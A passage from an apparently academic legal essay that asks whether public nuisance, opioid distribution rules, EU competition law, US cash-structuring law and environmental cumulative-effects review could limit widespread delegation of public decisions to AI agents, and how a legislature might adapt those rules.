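Diffuse delegation would be a public nuisance only if it interfered with a public right. The commentary to section 821B explains that a public right is collective, not just an individual right that many people happen to have. Pollution that spoils the water for a hundred landowners is not a public nuisance for that reason alone, but it becomes one if it kills the fish in a navigable river and so deprives the whole community of fishing. Control over public decisions is also collective. In the planning case, no resident owns a separate part of the state's ability to manage without AI, and all residents lose that ability together.

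But the rights that courts have recognised are mostly more tangible, such as passage along highways and rivers, and public health, safety and comfort. Centuries ago the category was much looser, and prosecutors used it against people who concealed treasure or dug up a church wall. Modern judges have tended to narrow it. In 2005, the House of Lords rejected "morals" as part of the standard English definition. In the planning case, applicants still receive their decisions, so nobody's health or comfort has to suffer. If the agents later failed and building stopped, a claimant could plausibly complain of public inconvenience, but the complaint would be about the stoppage rather than the earlier loss of human control.

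Smith's lawyers proposed a public right to a safe and habitable climate system, partly because people cannot exercise their other rights without one. The Supreme Court of New Zealand did not have to rule on this right, because Smith had also relied on familiar rights such as public health and safety. A claimant in the planning case might adapt the argument by saying that people also need institutions under their control to protect their roads, rivers and health. But the claimant would have little else to rely on, and none of the judgments discussed here recognises a right to such institutions.

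### The defence of lawful authority

Even if a court recognised the right, the authorities would point out that state law lets them delegate. The New Zealand judges held that a public nuisance need not involve any separate illegality, and they found that the country's emissions trading scheme neither authorised emissions nor protected emitters from lawsuits. Under the commentary to section 821B, which is less favourable to claimants, conduct that a statute or regulation fully authorises does not lead to tort liability. The state law in the planning case looks like full authorisation because it describes delegation of this kind and permits every authority to do it.

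A claimant could answer that the legislature authorised each delegation but not the shortage. The older cases give this some support. The defendants in *Thorpe* had a right to use the passage, and the mill owners in *Warren* had a right to use the creek, but neither right covered uses that together prevented a neighbour from enjoying his own right. English courts also tend to excuse a nuisance only if it is an inevitable result of what the statute authorises. The claimant could argue that the shortage is not inevitable, because an authority could delegate its decisions and still keep its planners.

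But those property rights were already limited to reasonable use. A judge who read an unwritten limit of 700 into a law that gives all 1,000 authorities the same power would come much closer to legislating. I expect most courts would refuse.

 A law-following AI would therefore have no basis in nuisance law, as it stands, for refusing the 751st request.

The contributor rule is more useful as a pattern for a statute. The table lists nuisance law's answer to each of the five questions and how a legislature could adapt it for the planning case.

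| Question | Nuisance law as it stands | If copied for delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Each contributor, even if the claimant sues only one; the position of suppliers is unsettled | Each authority that delegates, and possibly its provider |
| What does it add up? | The effects of all the contributions on one property or one public right | The authorities that have delegated first decisions |
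| At what level does the total become unlawful? | When the interference is substantial and unreasonable, which a judge decides case by case | Above a fixed number, such as 700, that an AI agent can check in advance |
| What makes one act count? | It adds to the nuisance and, if it would be reasonable alone, the contributor knows about the others | It takes or keeps the total above the limit, as a public register shows |
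| What must the contributor then do? | Stop, or pay for its own share of the damage | Keep enough trained planners, or pay a share of the cost of training them |

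## Opioid litigation: lawful sales summed into a public harm

Thousands of American state and local governments sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies over prescription opioids, which are addictive painkillers. The governments claimed that the companies had together supplied so many pills that the resulting addiction was a public nuisance. These companies were further from the harm than the Baltimore butcher and the New York tanneries, because they made, shipped or dispensed an approved medicine that doctors had prescribed. The butcher and the tanneries had polluted the water themselves.

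In 2017, Cabell County, West Virginia, and the city of Huntington sued the three largest American drug distributors, AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson. Newsday reports that the governments accused the companies of distributing 81 million pills in the county over eight years. The Fourth Circuit's 2025 appeals judgment in the case, *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, records that more than 10 per cent of the area's nearly 150,000 people were or had been addicted to opioids by 2017.

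Most individual steps in the supply of these pills were lawful. Under the federal Controlled Substances Act, opioids may pass only between businesses and doctors registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A doctor may prescribe them for pain, a pharmacist may fill a valid prescription, and a distributor may restock the pharmacy. From the 1990s, doctors paid more attention to pain and prescribed more opioids for it. The trial judge found no evidence that the distributors had caused this change.

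The governments accused manufacturers of deceptive marketing and distributors of shipping orders that federal rules required them to stop. They also argued that the volume of opioids sold was unreasonable in itself. Only this last argument resembles a complaint about diffuse delegation, where every individual act is lawful.

### The duty to catch a suspicious order

The federal rule on distributors, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), addresses a concern about the total supply by requiring distributors to check individual orders. According to the Fourth Circuit, a distributor must take three steps.

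1. It designs and runs a system to detect suspicious orders, which include orders of unusual size, orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern, and orders of unusual frequency.
2. It reports every suspicious order to the DEA.
3. It then refuses to ship the order, or investigates and ships only if it finds that the drugs are unlikely to reach illegal channels.

A distributor knows its own sales but not everyone else's. DEA investigators can combine reports from the whole supply chain to look for illegal activity that no single company could see.

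The rule does not define "unusual" with a number, so the distributors set their own monthly limits. AmerisourceBergen set a pharmacy's limit for a drug at three times its average monthly orders over the previous four months. Suppose a pharmacy ordered 9,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 11,000 pills in four successive months. Its average is 10,000, so its limit for the fifth month is 30,000. By the 25th it has received 29,000 pills, and it orders another 2,000. Nobody would have noticed an order of that size in the first week, but this one would bring the month's total to 31,000, so the distributor holds it. An employee then checks the pharmacy's history before deciding whether the order is suspicious.

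The 2,000 pills matter because of the 29,000 that came before them, much as the 701st delegation in the planning case matters because of the previous 700. The distributor only has to compare the order with a limit and then investigate. It does not have to prove that these pills would cause anyone's addiction.

A limit based on past orders can rise along with the problem. If the same pharmacy takes 28,000 pills in the fifth month, it stays within its limit, and its four-month average rises to 14,750, which makes the next limit 44,250. If it then takes 44,000 in the sixth month, the limit for the seventh becomes 69,750, more than double the original, although the pharmacy has never reached a limit. Such growth might still count as a departure from a normal pattern under the federal rule, which does not depend on any company's formula. The DEA did not endorse a particular formula.

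Cardinal set its limit at four times the average for pharmacies of a similar size. This can identify a pharmacy that orders far more than others of its size, but if every pharmacy in the group doubles its orders, the limit doubles too, so the increase puts none of them over it.

Between 2007 and 2011 AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders above its limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them, about 2 per cent, to the DEA. Staff could clear an order after reviewing it, so the other 759 were not necessarily suspicious. The distributors also raised limits by hand. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned some pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so that they could ask for higher ones before the company had to report their orders. McKesson appears to have raised one pharmacy's limit by about 30 per cent because it was marketing its opioid business aggressively to doctors.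 In the example above, a 30 per cent increase would raise the limit to 39,000, and the order for 2,000 pills would go through without review.

### Four states that rejected or limited the theory

Oklahoma sued three manufacturers in 2017, but by trial only the public nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson remained. Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021) explains that the trial judge ordered the company to pay $572 million, the cost of one year of the state's plan to repair the damage. He later reduced this to $465 million because of a calculation error. The company had 3 per cent of the opioid market, according to Clausen Miller's *Pain-killer*. If the judge had apportioned the $465 million by market share, Johnson & Johnson would have owed about $14 million.

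On 9 November 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma (2021) reversed the judgment, holding that the manufacture, marketing and sale of prescription opioids were not a public nuisance. The vote was 5 to 1, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021), and the dissenting judge thought the majority had read the state's nuisance statute too narrowly. The majority reasoned that Oklahoma courts had for a century limited public nuisance liability to crimes that were nuisances and to conduct that physically injured property or made it uninhabitable. It also objected to holding one manufacturer liable for "the acts not of one manufacturer, but an industry". This was an objection to aggregation, which the older river cases had allowed.

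In the same month, three California counties and the city of Oakland lost a trial against four manufacturers. Judge Peter Wilson of the Orange County Superior Court accepted that prescriptions had risen sharply, but found that the governments had not shown how many of the additional prescriptions were medically inappropriate. He refused to treat harm from appropriate prescriptions as a public nuisance. Under his approach, a court must exclude the proper sales before adding up the rest. A court that did the same in the planning case would have nothing to add up, because every authority delegated lawfully.

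In Ohio the outcome depended on a statute. A federal jury had found the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart responsible for a public nuisance in Lake and Trumbull counties, and in 2022 a judge ordered them to pay $650.9 million, according to Loveland Magazine's *Ohio Supreme Court*. The federal appeals court then asked Ohio's highest court whether the state's Product Liability Act had abolished such claims. Under the disputed sentence, quoted in Dechert (2024), a product liability claim "also includes" a public nuisance claim about the sale or supply of a product. The counties read this as an example of claims already within the definition, while the pharmacies argued that it expanded the definition.

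On 10 December 2024 the Supreme Court of Ohio agreed with the pharmacies. According to Court News Ohio, the counties could sue only by following the procedures in the Act. The decision removed the legal basis for the $650.9 million judgment but did not settle whether lawful sales can add up to a public harm.

In April 2026, Maryland's highest court vacated Baltimore's judgment against McKesson and Cencora. A jury had awarded the city $266 million, which the trial judge cut to $153 million. The Spokesman-Review's *Maryland Supreme Court vacates Baltimore’s $153 million opioid verdict, sends case back* reports that the judges relied on their recent ruling in a similar suit by Anne Arundel County. According to Andre Davis, a retired federal judge and former Baltimore city solicitor, that ruling held that Maryland law does not allow the city's claim and that federal law would override it anyway.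 The case returned to the trial court, where Davis expects it to end.

### Huntington's two defeats

In 2022 Judge David Faber ruled against Huntington and Cabell County after hearing 70 witnesses. He predicted that West Virginia's courts would confine public nuisance to interference with public property or resources. He found that the distributors had acted reasonably, because they supplied medicine that doctors prescribed in good faith. Even if they had been careless, he thought, the later acts of doctors, pharmacists and people who diverted pills to illegal use had broken the chain of causation. He also rejected the governments' $2.5 billion plan for treatment and prevention because it would pay to repair the harm rather than restrict the distributors' conduct.

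The Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's highest court whether the distribution of opioids could be a public nuisance under state law. In May 2025 that court declined to answer because the parties still disputed the facts. The Fourth Circuit therefore predicted how the state court would rule, and on 28 October 2025 it set aside Faber's judgment on every main point.

The appeals judges held that West Virginia's broad definition of public nuisance does not exclude products. If a defendant broke no law, a court decides whether its conduct was unreasonable by weighing how useful the conduct was against how serious the harm was and how easily the defendant could have avoided it. Faber had applied this test after deciding that the distributors' only duty was to avoid pharmacies that in effect served the illegal market. The appeals judges held that the duty applies to every order, reasoning that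 much of the damage has already happened by the time a pharmacy serves the illegal market.

The judges also told Faber to reconsider causation. Under West Virginia law, a careless supplier is still liable for harm that other people later help to cause, if their acts were reasonably foreseeable. In a given year, the top 1 per cent of prescribers in Cabell County prescribed over 40 per cent of its opioids. Two doctors together prescribed more than 24 million pills over many years and eventually lost their licences. The distributors had access to data that could have revealed such prescribers, so Faber had to consider whether they could have foreseen the excessive prescribing. The judges added that an order to remedy a nuisance can include money for treatment.

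On 18 November 2026 Faber again ruled for the distributors. Jenkins (2026), in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*, quotes his conclusion that "overprescribing—and not illegal prescribing—drove the volume". Faber asked how a wholesaler could act unreasonably by filling bulk orders for drugs that doctors had prescribed in good faith. Varona (2026), in *Opioid Sellers Prevail Again In W.Va. After 4th Circ. Reversal*, reports that he also found no proof that anyone had diverted the pills while the distributors controlled them. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would appeal.

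Faber's second ruling leaves intact the Fourth Circuit's view that oversupply of a product can be a public nuisance in West Virginia, but it shows how hard the claim is to prove when the defendant can attribute each sale to someone else's lawful decision. Courts elsewhere remain divided. The Fourth Circuit cited federal decisions from Alaska, California and Washington state that allowed nuisance claims over opioids or other lawful products to proceed.

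### Why the settlements prove little

Most of the governments' suits ended in nationwide settlements that could be worth more than $50 billion in total, according to Newsday, which found no decisive trend among the cases that went to trial. A company can have reason to pay a large sum to avoid a lawsuit even if the claim is weak. If it has a 95 per cent chance of winning but would owe $20 billion if it lost, its expected loss is $1 billion before legal fees, and it might sensibly pay that much without accepting the plaintiffs' theory.

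The number of suits increases the pressure to settle. In August 2026 two pharmacy benefit managers, companies that administer drug coverage for insurers and employers, asked a federal appeals court to intervene in the remaining opioid litigation. They complained that the judge was forcing them to "settle for enormous sums or litigate for years hundreds of cases" (Overley, 2026, *PBMs Hammer Opioid Judge In Last-Ditch Gambit At 6th Circ*). In October the appeals court agreed that the judge had clearly abused his authority by allowing hundreds of new cases at once (Overley, 2026, *6th Circ. Blocks 100s Of Opioid MDL Cases Targeting PBMs*). The settlements pay for treatment, but they do not establish that the companies' lawful sales added up to an unlawful whole.

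### Social media in the 2026 trials

Governments and families have brought comparable suits against social-media companies, but the best-known verdict did not concern public nuisance. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health when she was a child. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the main allegations were negligence and failure to warn. The jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta, Instagram's owner, and 30 per cent to YouTube. Because the case concerned injury to one user, the jury did not have to add up harm across a population. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

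New Mexico offers the clearest example of nuisance law being applied to social media. In March a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for violating state child exploitation laws. Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) reports that in August a court there issued a $567 million judgment that treated Meta as a public nuisance. Because a jury had already found that Meta broke state law, the case is weak evidence that lawful conduct alone would be enough for nuisance liability.

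Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Like the opioid settlements, the agreement is poor evidence for any legal theory behind the claims, because it ended a trial.

### Should nuisance apply to lawful products?

Opponents' best argument is that a seller could not know in advance how many lawful sales were too many. Almost any useful product harms someone, and Faber warned in 2022 that nuisance law would invite suits over every product with a known risk, whatever its benefits. The third *Restatement of Torts* calls public nuisance an "inapt vehicle" for harm from products, which it leaves to product liability law. Beck (2022), in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, argues that the doctrine is so vague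 that plaintiffs could apply it to everything. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that opposes these suits, says they already range from climate change to local car thefts.

The best argument on the other side is that product liability law misses much of the harm. The Fourth Circuit explained that product liability compensates particular people for their own injuries, while public nuisance protects a whole community, including people who never used the product. A Huntington resident who never took an opioid might still live with more crime and falling property values. Public health groups made a related argument in the West Virginia appeal. *The National Association of County and City Health Officials Files Amicus Brief* says the oversupply caused a continuing crisis, and the community needed treatment and prevention programmes to repair it.

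This is a good reason to give a community some remedy, but a distributor cannot use it to work out how many pills are too many. The suspicious-order rule is more useful because it gives the distributor something to check before shipping, although it sets no number for what counts as "unusual". It also lets a court penalise a failure to check without declaring the whole trade unlawful.

### What an AI provider could learn from a drug distributor

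In the planning case, the three AI providers resemble the distributors. They could have foreseen that authorities would stop training planners, just as a distributor with good data could foresee that some doctors would prescribe too much. But the providers could reply, as the distributors did, that they only filled lawful orders, and their defence would be stronger because no existing rule requires them to examine those orders. The opioid rulings therefore give a law-following AI no reason to refuse the 751st request. However, an AI agent that handled a drug distributor's orders would break federal rules if it shipped a suspicious order without investigating.

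A legislature could place a similar duty on AI providers, but it should set a fixed limit rather than copy the word "unusual". Each authority hands over the same kind of decision once, so the 701st request looks just like the first. The duty would also need a shared register, because even the largest provider supplies only half of the authorities that have delegated and could not detect the problem from its own sales.

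| Question | Opioid law as it stands | If copied for delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | The federal rule binds distributors; nuisance law may also reach makers and pharmacies in some states | Providers of AI agents |
| What does it add up? | The rule compares an order with other orders; a nuisance suit adds up years of supply to a community | All authorities in the state that have delegated first decisions, whichever provider they use |
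| At what level does the total become unlawful? | The rule sets no total, only a test of unusual size, pattern or frequency; in a nuisance suit a judge decides what is unreasonable | Above a fixed number, such as 700, that does not rise with demand |
| What makes one act count? | The order is suspicious; in a nuisance suit, the defendant's conduct was also a legal cause of the harm | The register shows that the new delegation would take or keep the total above the limit |
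| What must the contributor then do? | Report the order, then refuse it or investigate before shipping; a company that loses a nuisance suit may have to pay for repairs | Report the request and hold it until the authority shows that it will keep enough trained planners |

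## Contracts and transactions judged as part of a set

A drug distributor checks a pharmacy's latest order against orders it already knows about. European competition law goes further and can void part of an ordinary contract because of similar contracts that strangers have signed. US competition law has a weaker version of this idea. The US law on cash deposits also adds up small transactions, but only those made by or for the same person.

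### A pub lease in Frankfurt

In May 1985 Stergios Delimitis rented a pub in Frankfurt from the brewery Henninger Bräu. The contract required him to buy his beer from the brewery and his soft drinks from its subsidiaries. He had to buy at least 132 hectolitres of beer a year or pay a penalty. He ended the contract at the end of 1986, and the brewery kept 6,032.15 marks of his deposit for rent, the penalty and other costs. Delimitis sued for the money, arguing that the contract was void under what is now Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition.

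One pub's beer contract could hardly restrict competition across Germany, but breweries had similar ties with about 60 per cent of the country's outlets, according to a figure the European Commission accepted. A Frankfurt appeal court asked the European Court of Justice whether it could take all these contracts into account. In *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991), the Court answered that a beer contract falls under the prohibition on agreements that restrict competition only if it meets two conditions.

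1. It must be difficult for new competitors to enter the market, or for existing ones to grow, given all the similar contracts and the other circumstances.
2. The contract in question must contribute significantly to closing the market.

For the first condition, the judges defined the market as beer sold in pubs and restaurants throughout the country. They excluded beer sold in shops because people in a pub also pay for the service. A court then considers how many outlets are tied and how many are free, how long the ties last and how much beer they cover. Even a large number of ties does not prove that the market is inaccessible, since a newcomer might buy an existing brewery, open new pubs or sell through independent wholesalers. If the market remains accessible, none of the contracts is unlawful on this ground.

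If the market is closed, only breweries that contribute appreciably to closing it are responsible. A brewery's contribution depends on its market share, the proportion of outlets it ties and the length of its contracts. A small brewery that ties its pubs for many years may do as much to close the market as a stronger one that regularly releases its pubs.

The judges set no percentages and left the German court to apply the test. They also held that only the prohibited clauses are void if the rest of the contract can stand without them. A publican might therefore keep his lease and be free to buy other beer.

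### The Commission's thresholds

The European Commission has since set numerical thresholds for both conditions. Its De Minimis Notice of 2014 describes agreements too minor to restrict competition appreciably. The Commission's *Guidelines on vertical restraints* (2022) explain that an agreement between a supplier and a buyer who do not compete with each other is normally too minor if neither has more than 15 per cent of the market. Where parallel networks of contracts together restrict competition, the limit falls to 5 per cent, and the Commission does not generally regard a supplier at or below that level as contributing significantly to the restriction. It also considers the networks unlikely to close the market through their combined effect if they cover less than 30 per cent of it. According to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert EU Commission Adopts Revised Safe Harbor Rules for Minor Agreements*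 (2014), a company may exceed its limit by up to two percentage points for two years without losing this protection.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022), known as the vertical block exemption, provides a separate safe harbour for most agreements between suppliers and buyers that each have no more than 30 per cent of the market. An exclusive purchasing tie can last up to five years, or longer if the supplier owns the buyer's premises. The Commission or a national authority can withdraw the exemption if similar contracts have harmful cumulative effects. If parallel networks cover more than 50 per cent of a market, the Commission may also suspend the exemption for that whole market, but only after giving companies at least six months' notice. The contracts then return to ordinary assessment under Article 101 and do not automatically become unlawful.

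The block exemption is in force until 31 May 2034. The thresholds in the De Minimis Notice also appear to remain in force, because the 2022 guidelines still rely on the notice and *Antitrust* (2026), a timetable of EU competition reviews from 2024 to 2029, does not list a revision of it.

Suppose a country has 10,000 pubs, all of which sell the same amount of beer and belong to their publicans. A large brewer has 35 per cent of the pub market and ties 2,500 pubs. A small brewer has 3 per cent and ties 200, and other brewers tie 3,300. Every tying contract uses the same wording and lasts three years. Altogether the brewers tie 6,000 pubs, or 60 per cent, and a newcomer has no practical way around the ties.

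The market is closed in both brewers' cases. The small brewer has less than 5 per cent of the market and does not contribute significantly to the closure, so its ties remain valid. The large brewer ties a quarter of all pubs, so its contracts are prohibited unless it proves that their benefits outweigh the harm. Without that proof, the large brewer's publican would be free to buy other beer, while a neighbour who had signed an identical contract with the small brewer would not.

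If the large brewer had 25 per cent of the market, the block exemption would protect its ties until an authority withdrew it, and the withdrawal would not be retroactive. Before a withdrawal, a law-following AI asked to draft these contracts for the brewer would have no reason to refuse, even if the market were already closed.

The thresholds show when a closer assessment is necessary, but they do not determine its result. In one of the European Commission's examples, a market leader with a 40 per cent share makes 90 per cent of its sales through retailers that may buy only from it. It therefore ties 36 per cent of the market, and its rivals tie another 10 per cent. The Commission thinks the leader's contracts would probably fail. In another example, a producer with the same market share makes 80 per cent of its sales under contracts that require resellers to buy 75 per cent of their needs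 from it. Its tied share is

0.75 × 0.80 × 40 per cent = 24 per cent.

Rivals tie about 25 per cent, so 49 per cent of the market is closed, compared with 46 per cent in the first example. But the Commission thinks these contracts are probably lawful, because resellers can leave after two years, the producer's loans help resellers that banks will not finance, and two newcomers have recently won about 8 per cent of the market.

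### Why the supplier's whole bundle counts

One pub among 10,000 is 0.01 per cent of the market, so no contract would contribute significantly if a court weighed each one separately. *Delimitis* avoids this by considering the brewery's contracts together. The publican's tie becomes void because his brewery has tied thousands of other pubs, almost regardless of his own pub's effect on the market.

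How a single contract is judged therefore depends on its supplier, although a court may consider a supplier's short-notice contracts separately from its longer ones. The test also puts the burden on the party best able to assess the total. A large brewer knows how many pubs it has tied and can estimate its rivals' networks, whereas a publican would struggle to do either. Unlike in the nuisance case of the two organists, no one has to prove that the brewer knew about the other contracts.

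A tie can be good for each publican who accepts it and still be bad for publicans as a group. The brewery may offer cheap loans or equipment in return, and one publican's refusal would not open the market. The European Commission accepts that a tie may be in an individual buyer's interest, but warns against concluding that all the ties together benefit buyers. Diffuse delegation can likewise be good for each person who delegates and bad for them as a group.

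### Standard Stations and what remains of it

The US Supreme Court had considered rivals' contracts four decades before *Delimitis*, in *Standard Oil Company of California v. United States* (1949), usually called *Standard Stations*. Standard sold 23 per cent of the petrol in the seven western states at issue, but only 6.7 per cent of the total went through independent stations that had agreed to buy only from Standard. Its six leading competitors sold another 42.5 per cent through service stations, and the major companies used similar exclusive contracts. Fewer than 2 per cent of stations sold more than one company's petrol.

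The Court held, by five votes to four, that Standard's contracts violated section 3 of the Clayton Act, which forbids exclusive sales of goods that may substantially lessen competition. Justice Frankfurter did not require an agreement between Standard and its rivals, reasoning that such contracts could allow the established companies to keep newcomers out "collectively, even though not collusively". Justice Douglas warned in dissent that the oil companies would respond by replacing independent dealers with their own stations. A rule against AI providers' contracts could have a similar side effect if large organisations ran their own models instead.

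Later US cases kept the requirement that exclusive contracts close off a substantial share of the market, but made it harder to meet. In *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year coal contract that covered less than 1 per cent of the market. It told courts to consider the parties' strength and the contract's probable effects as well as its size. The Court distinguished *Standard Stations* partly because exclusive contracts had been common throughout the petrol industry.

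In *Paddock Publications v. Chicago Tribune* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to add together the exclusive contracts of two rival newspapers that had not colluded. Another appeals court observed in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001) that exclusive contracts usually have to close off roughly 40 or 50 per cent of a market to violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. Standard's 6.7 per cent would fall far short. An industry-wide practice can still matter in the US, but *Delimitis* is now a much clearer precedent for adding together the contracts of unconnected firms.

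### Splitting a cash deposit

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the federal government. Splitting a transaction to evade this report, known as structuring, is a crime under 31 U.S.C. 5324. Suppose a woman has $27,000 in cash and deposits $9,000 on each of three days. If she does this to avoid the report, she commits a crime, even though each deposit is below the reporting threshold. The same deposits would be lawful if she were just depositing her restaurant's daily takings of $9,000.

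The gambler in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each to pay a casino debt. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the jury did not have to find that he knew structuring transactions this way was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge later that year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to evade the reporting requirement.

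The law can also count acts by several people together. If three friends each deposit $9,000 of the woman's cash to help her evade the report, the law counts their deposits together because they serve her purpose. Three strangers who each deposit $9,000 of their own money at the same branch break no law, although the bank receives the same total.

| Question | Tied contracts in EU law | Structuring in US law |
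|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | Suppliers that contribute appreciably to closing the market | The person who splits a transaction, and anyone who helps |
| What does it add up? | Similar contracts throughout the market, including those of rivals | Cash transactions that serve one person's purpose |
| At what level does the total become unlawful? | When newcomers cannot readily enter, which is unlikely if the networks cover less than 30 per cent | No total is unlawful; the report is due above $10,000 |
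| What makes one act count? | It belongs to the bundle of a supplier that contributes significantly | The person makes it to evade the report |
| What must the contributor then do? | Drop the tie or prove that its benefits outweigh the harm | Stop splitting the transaction to avoid the report |

### Why other people's acts are harder to add up

The depositor knows about all her own deposits and can stop at any time. She also started with one sum that would have triggered a report if she had deposited it all at once. The law adds up the smaller deposits and treats them as the single transaction she disguised. She could therefore have foreseen everything that a rule against structuring requires of her.

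A brewer does not control how many pubs its rivals tie to their beer. If they tie more, the market may close to new competitors and the brewer's existing contracts may become unlawful, although it has done nothing new. The brewers' contracts were also never a single transaction that was later divided, so there is no original transaction to restore. A rule that adds up the contracts has to create a new responsibility for the total and specify who bears it.

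*Delimitis* addresses this partly by assigning responsibility according to the size and length of each supplier's contribution, rather than the order in which the suppliers signed their contracts. A rule that stopped only the latest contributor would be easier to apply, but it would favour whoever acted first. The exemption for insignificant contributors and the advance protection of the block exemption also make the burden easier to justify. These protections make sense only because the rule covers otherwise lawful conduct.

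A legislature could copy both approaches for AI. Suppose a hospital needed public approval to delegate all its treatment decisions, but not to delegate those of one department. A hospital that delegated one department at a time to avoid approval would be structuring its delegation. An AI agent might detect this from the hospital's records. But such a rule would not cover a hundred hospitals that each delegated one department for ordinary reasons.

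### Copying *Delimitis* for an AI provider

EU competition law could apply to an AI provider that required its business customers to buy nearly all their AI services from it for several years. A court would examine the provider's contracts much as it examines a brewery's. But Article 101 covers restrictions in agreements between businesses, and delegating decisions to an AI does not by itself restrict anyone's choice of supplier. A company may delegate all its decisions and still be free to change providers at any time. The article also usually does not apply to a public body exercising official powers.

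A rule copied for AI delegation would need to test whether people can take decisions back, instead of whether competing suppliers have access. A regulator would first assess whether organisations could still take a particular kind of work back from AI agents. It could count the organisations that still employed trained staff and examine how long it would take to train more. It would then assess whether one provider's customers, taken together, contributed significantly to the difficulty of taking the work back. With a 5 per cent threshold, the rule would exclude very small providers but cover all three providers in the planning case.

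*Delimitis* also suggests how such a rule could distinguish between delegations. The contract allowed the publican to buy beer from other member states, and the European Court of Justice held that such a clause takes a contract outside the prohibition if it gives other suppliers a real opportunity. But the publican could buy little from them if the contract's minimum purchase used up most of what the pub normally sold. Similarly, a rule modelled on the one in *Delimitis* could exempt delegations that people could actually reverse. A contractual right to return to human decisions would not be enough if the customer no longer had anyone able to make them.

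The provider would have to apply this rule to its customers as a group. Like a duty modelled on the rules for suspicious drug orders, the rule would depend on shared information, here the regulator's published finding about the total. A law-following AI could then check that finding and its provider's position, and refuse a new delegation or accept it on conditions.

Without this change of purpose, competition law might protect the market for AI while people kept losing control. The European Commission lists higher prices, less choice, lower quality and less innovation among the harms of closed markets. Suppose ten AI providers compete on equal terms and every customer can switch at a day's notice. The market is open, but if the customers have delegated all their decisions and dismissed everyone who could resume making them, switching replaces one AI agent with another. Conversely, a single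 provider might shut out its rivals while people still made 95 per cent of the decisions.

Greater competition between providers could speed up delegation by making AI cheaper. More providers might still reduce Kolt's concern about agents that behave alike, if the providers used different underlying models. Article 101 also allows a restrictive agreement whose economic benefits outweigh its harm, if it meets conditions such as giving consumers a fair share of those benefits. A legislature writing a rule about public control would have to decide whether cheaper and faster decisions could ever justify a loss of control.

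## Cumulative-effects review in environmental law

Under environmental law, officials often add up effects in advance, whereas a court usually examines a brewery's contracts after the publicans have signed them. Before a government allows a mine, a road or a pig farm, an official estimates what the project would do together with everything else that affects the same place. A law-following AI is in a similar position because it also has to decide before anyone acts.

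The official chooses an area and a period, lists the other past and foreseeable projects that matter there, sets the baseline condition against which she measures change, and judges the total effect.

Suppose that trout survive in a river as long as it carries no more than 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. It carried 20 kilograms a day before any factories opened, and it carries 90 today. A proposed dairy would add 5 kilograms, and two other factories that have applied for permits would together add 10. If the official reviewing the dairy's permit adds only the dairy's phosphorus to today's level, she will get 95 kilograms and conclude that the trout will survive, but if all three open, the river will carry 105 kilograms and the trout will die.

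Her choice of area matters just as much. If she studies the whole river basin, which carries 900 kilograms a day, the dairy adds less than 1 per cent and the figures no longer show the danger to this one river. Her choice of baseline can also hide the problem. The dairy would increase today's load by only about 6 per cent, although the three projects together would bring the river to more than five times its original level. Once the dairy opens, its load becomes part of the next applicant's baseline, which rises to 95 kilograms a day.

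A recent American case under a different statute, the Endangered Species Act, depended on what counted as the baseline. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Affirms EPA’s “No Effects” ESA Determination* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that its new air quality rule would not affect protected species. Campaigners had pointed to the accumulated damage from years of pollution. The judges held that this damage would have continued without the rule, so it was part of the baseline and not an effect of the rule. This is the but-for test again, and it excludes the accumulated harm before any effects are added together.

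Laws also differ in what they require once the official has her total. A duty to study requires her to publish the figure of 105 but lets her approve the dairy anyway, while a duty to refuse requires her to turn it down. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, imposes a duty to study, and the European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 imposes a duty to refuse.

### Coal on the Northern Great Plains

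NEPA requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement before taking or recommending a major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1973 several environmental groups sued the officials who controlled federal coal in parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas. The groups wanted one impact statement for the whole region before the government allowed any more mining.

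In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court refused to require an environmental impact statement for the whole region. NEPA requires a statement on a proposal, and nobody had proposed a regional plan. Without one, the justices reasoned, officials could not predict how much mining there would be, so they had nothing definite to study. But the Court accepted the groups' basic premise that when several proposals with a cumulative effect on a region are pending before an agency at once, the agency must consider them together.

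The agency also chooses the region, and a court may overrule that choice only if it is arbitrary. The groups argued that each new mine would leave less water for the others. The government replied that the area had many independent water sources and only 30 active or proposed mines across 90,000 square miles, few of them within 50 miles of another.

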